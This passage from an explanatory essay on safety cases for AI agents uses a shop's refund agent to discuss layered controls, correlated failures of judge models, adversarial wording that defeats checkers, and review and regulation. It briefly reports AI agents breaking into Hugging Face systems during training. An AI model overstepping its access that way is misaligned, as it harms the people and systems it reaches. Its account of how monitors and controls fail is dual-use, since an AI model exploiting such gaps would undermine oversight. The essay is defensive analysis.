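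### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that nobody can find it by examining the parts one at a time. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, as expected, and the software mistook it for contact with the ground and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified, and the accident came from the interaction between them.

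The shop could have the same problem. Suppose its gate refuses any large refund without an approval on record, and a separate control closes a ticket after three refused calls. A supervisor approves the sofa refund by phone but enters the approval in the database an hour later. By then the agent has tried three times and the ticket is closed, so the customer gets no refund even though both controls met their specifications. People are part of the system too. If the shop starts rewarding supervisors for approving requests within a minute, they will probably stop reading the requests, but this won't invalidate any proof about the gate.

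Leveson's method of hazard analysis therefore starts with the harm to avoid and works back to the parts. For each action, analysts ask what happens if somebody fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too early or too late. For the refund, analysts would consider the case where the shop doesn't pay a customer it owes. The top claim above doesn't cover that case, and a chain of guarantees supporting it would not reveal the omission.

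The two views conflict less than they seem to. The refund limit splits into parts fairly cleanly because a list of ways to break it can be close to complete. A claim that the agent treats customers safely and fairly doesn't split cleanly, since nobody can list all the interactions that might undermine it. Bensalem and colleagues handle some interactions by passing warnings from the lower layers back up so that the agent can make a new plan, but their calculation covers only the guarantees written down.

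### Drift and shared causes of failure

The figures in the chain are valid only while the system and its surroundings stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, failing sensors lower the operational layer's rate from 0.90 to 0.75, which reduces the lower bound obtained by adding the layers' failure rates from 77% to 62%. Raising both of the other layers to 0.99 brings it up to only 73%. An attacker can have a larger effect than a bad sensor. Bensalem and colleagues cite a finding that leading models missed about 12% of direct requests outside their remit, but about 71% when the wording was adversarial. Their estimate for the operational layer assumes a dedicated checker and no attacker.

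Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build on a model from an outside supplier, which can update it without notice, so a company can't freeze the version it tested. Bensalem and colleagues accept that every probability must then be estimated again. The shop's solver proof would survive an update as long as the calls still pass the gate, because it doesn't depend on which model proposes a refund, but a judge model's miss rate would need to be measured again. This is a strong practical reason to rest the most important claims on formal rules.

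For smaller changes, Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts that weaken in proportion to how far reality departs from the assumption. This could work for the shop's records. A supervisor could have cancelled an approval since the gate's copy was made, and the shop can estimate how much that risk grows as the copy ages from a minute to a day. The approach is much harder to apply to language, because nobody has a good measure of how far a new customer's story is from the stories in the tests. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem.

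Bensalem and colleagues worry that several layers may rely on the same model, so that one attack or error defeats them all. They also write that more overlap between failures raises the true risk, but if each layer's own failure rate stays the same, more overlap lowers the chance that any layer fails. With rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, at least one layer fails in 23% of runs if the failures never coincide, but in only 10% if they coincide as much as possible. A shared cause becomes dangerous when it raises all the rates at once, as a bad model update might.

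Arguments that rely on backups are weaker when the controls fail in the same cases. Suppose the shop has two judge models check each large refund, and each misses 10% of fraudulent requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 1%. If both run on the same model and the same stories convince them, both could miss the same 10%. Testing each judge separately can't distinguish the two situations, so the shop would have to send the same fraudulent requests to both and count how often both miss one. Pairing a judge with a formal rule is probably better, because a convincing story has no effect on a comparison of amounts, but both would still fail if they relied on the same false approval record.

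### Who would check the case

In established industries, according to Yu and colleagues, the developer writes and reviews the safety case, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to search for the argument, and some judge the presentation instead. Yu and colleagues had four language models review safety cases. They found the models useful as assistants, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave comments too general to help, and the paper concludes that people are still needed. Newer models may do better, but a model that reviews a case about a similar model could have the same blind spots.

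Lee and colleagues propose software for the whole process. A builder would update the safety case whenever the developer tests or changes the system, a validator would help a government body or accredited third party check it, and a registry would keep each approved version. For an agent whose model changes every few months, the registry might be the most valuable part, because an auditor could see which version the evidence was about. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for letting developers choose whatever methods suit their system, but a regulator must then judge methods it may never have seen before.

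OpenAI moved in this direction after its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each case, any of them could veto the run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

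The veto is better than letting one team decide alone. But the reviewers that IT之家 lists all work for the company, and some would be responsible for the training run they are judging. The automatic pause would not have helped in June, when responders looked into the alert and advised against stopping the test. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports a later OpenAI proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each new level of capability. The proposal does not specify where the first level begins or how a developer would pass.

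OpenAI also supports mandatory national AI rules, and state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that the company's request includes independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before a model's release. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor with access to the shop's case could repeat the route tests and trace randomly chosen payments to their approvals, which would be more useful than checking that the documents exist.

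The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the controls themselves. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and their providers must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. A gate that logs each verdict would meet much of the recording duty. The oversight duty is harder to meet, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

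A furniture shop's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, whose list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The shop also doesn't develop frontier models. Unless an insurer, a large customer or the ombudsman asks for the agent's assurance case, only the people who wrote it are likely to check it.
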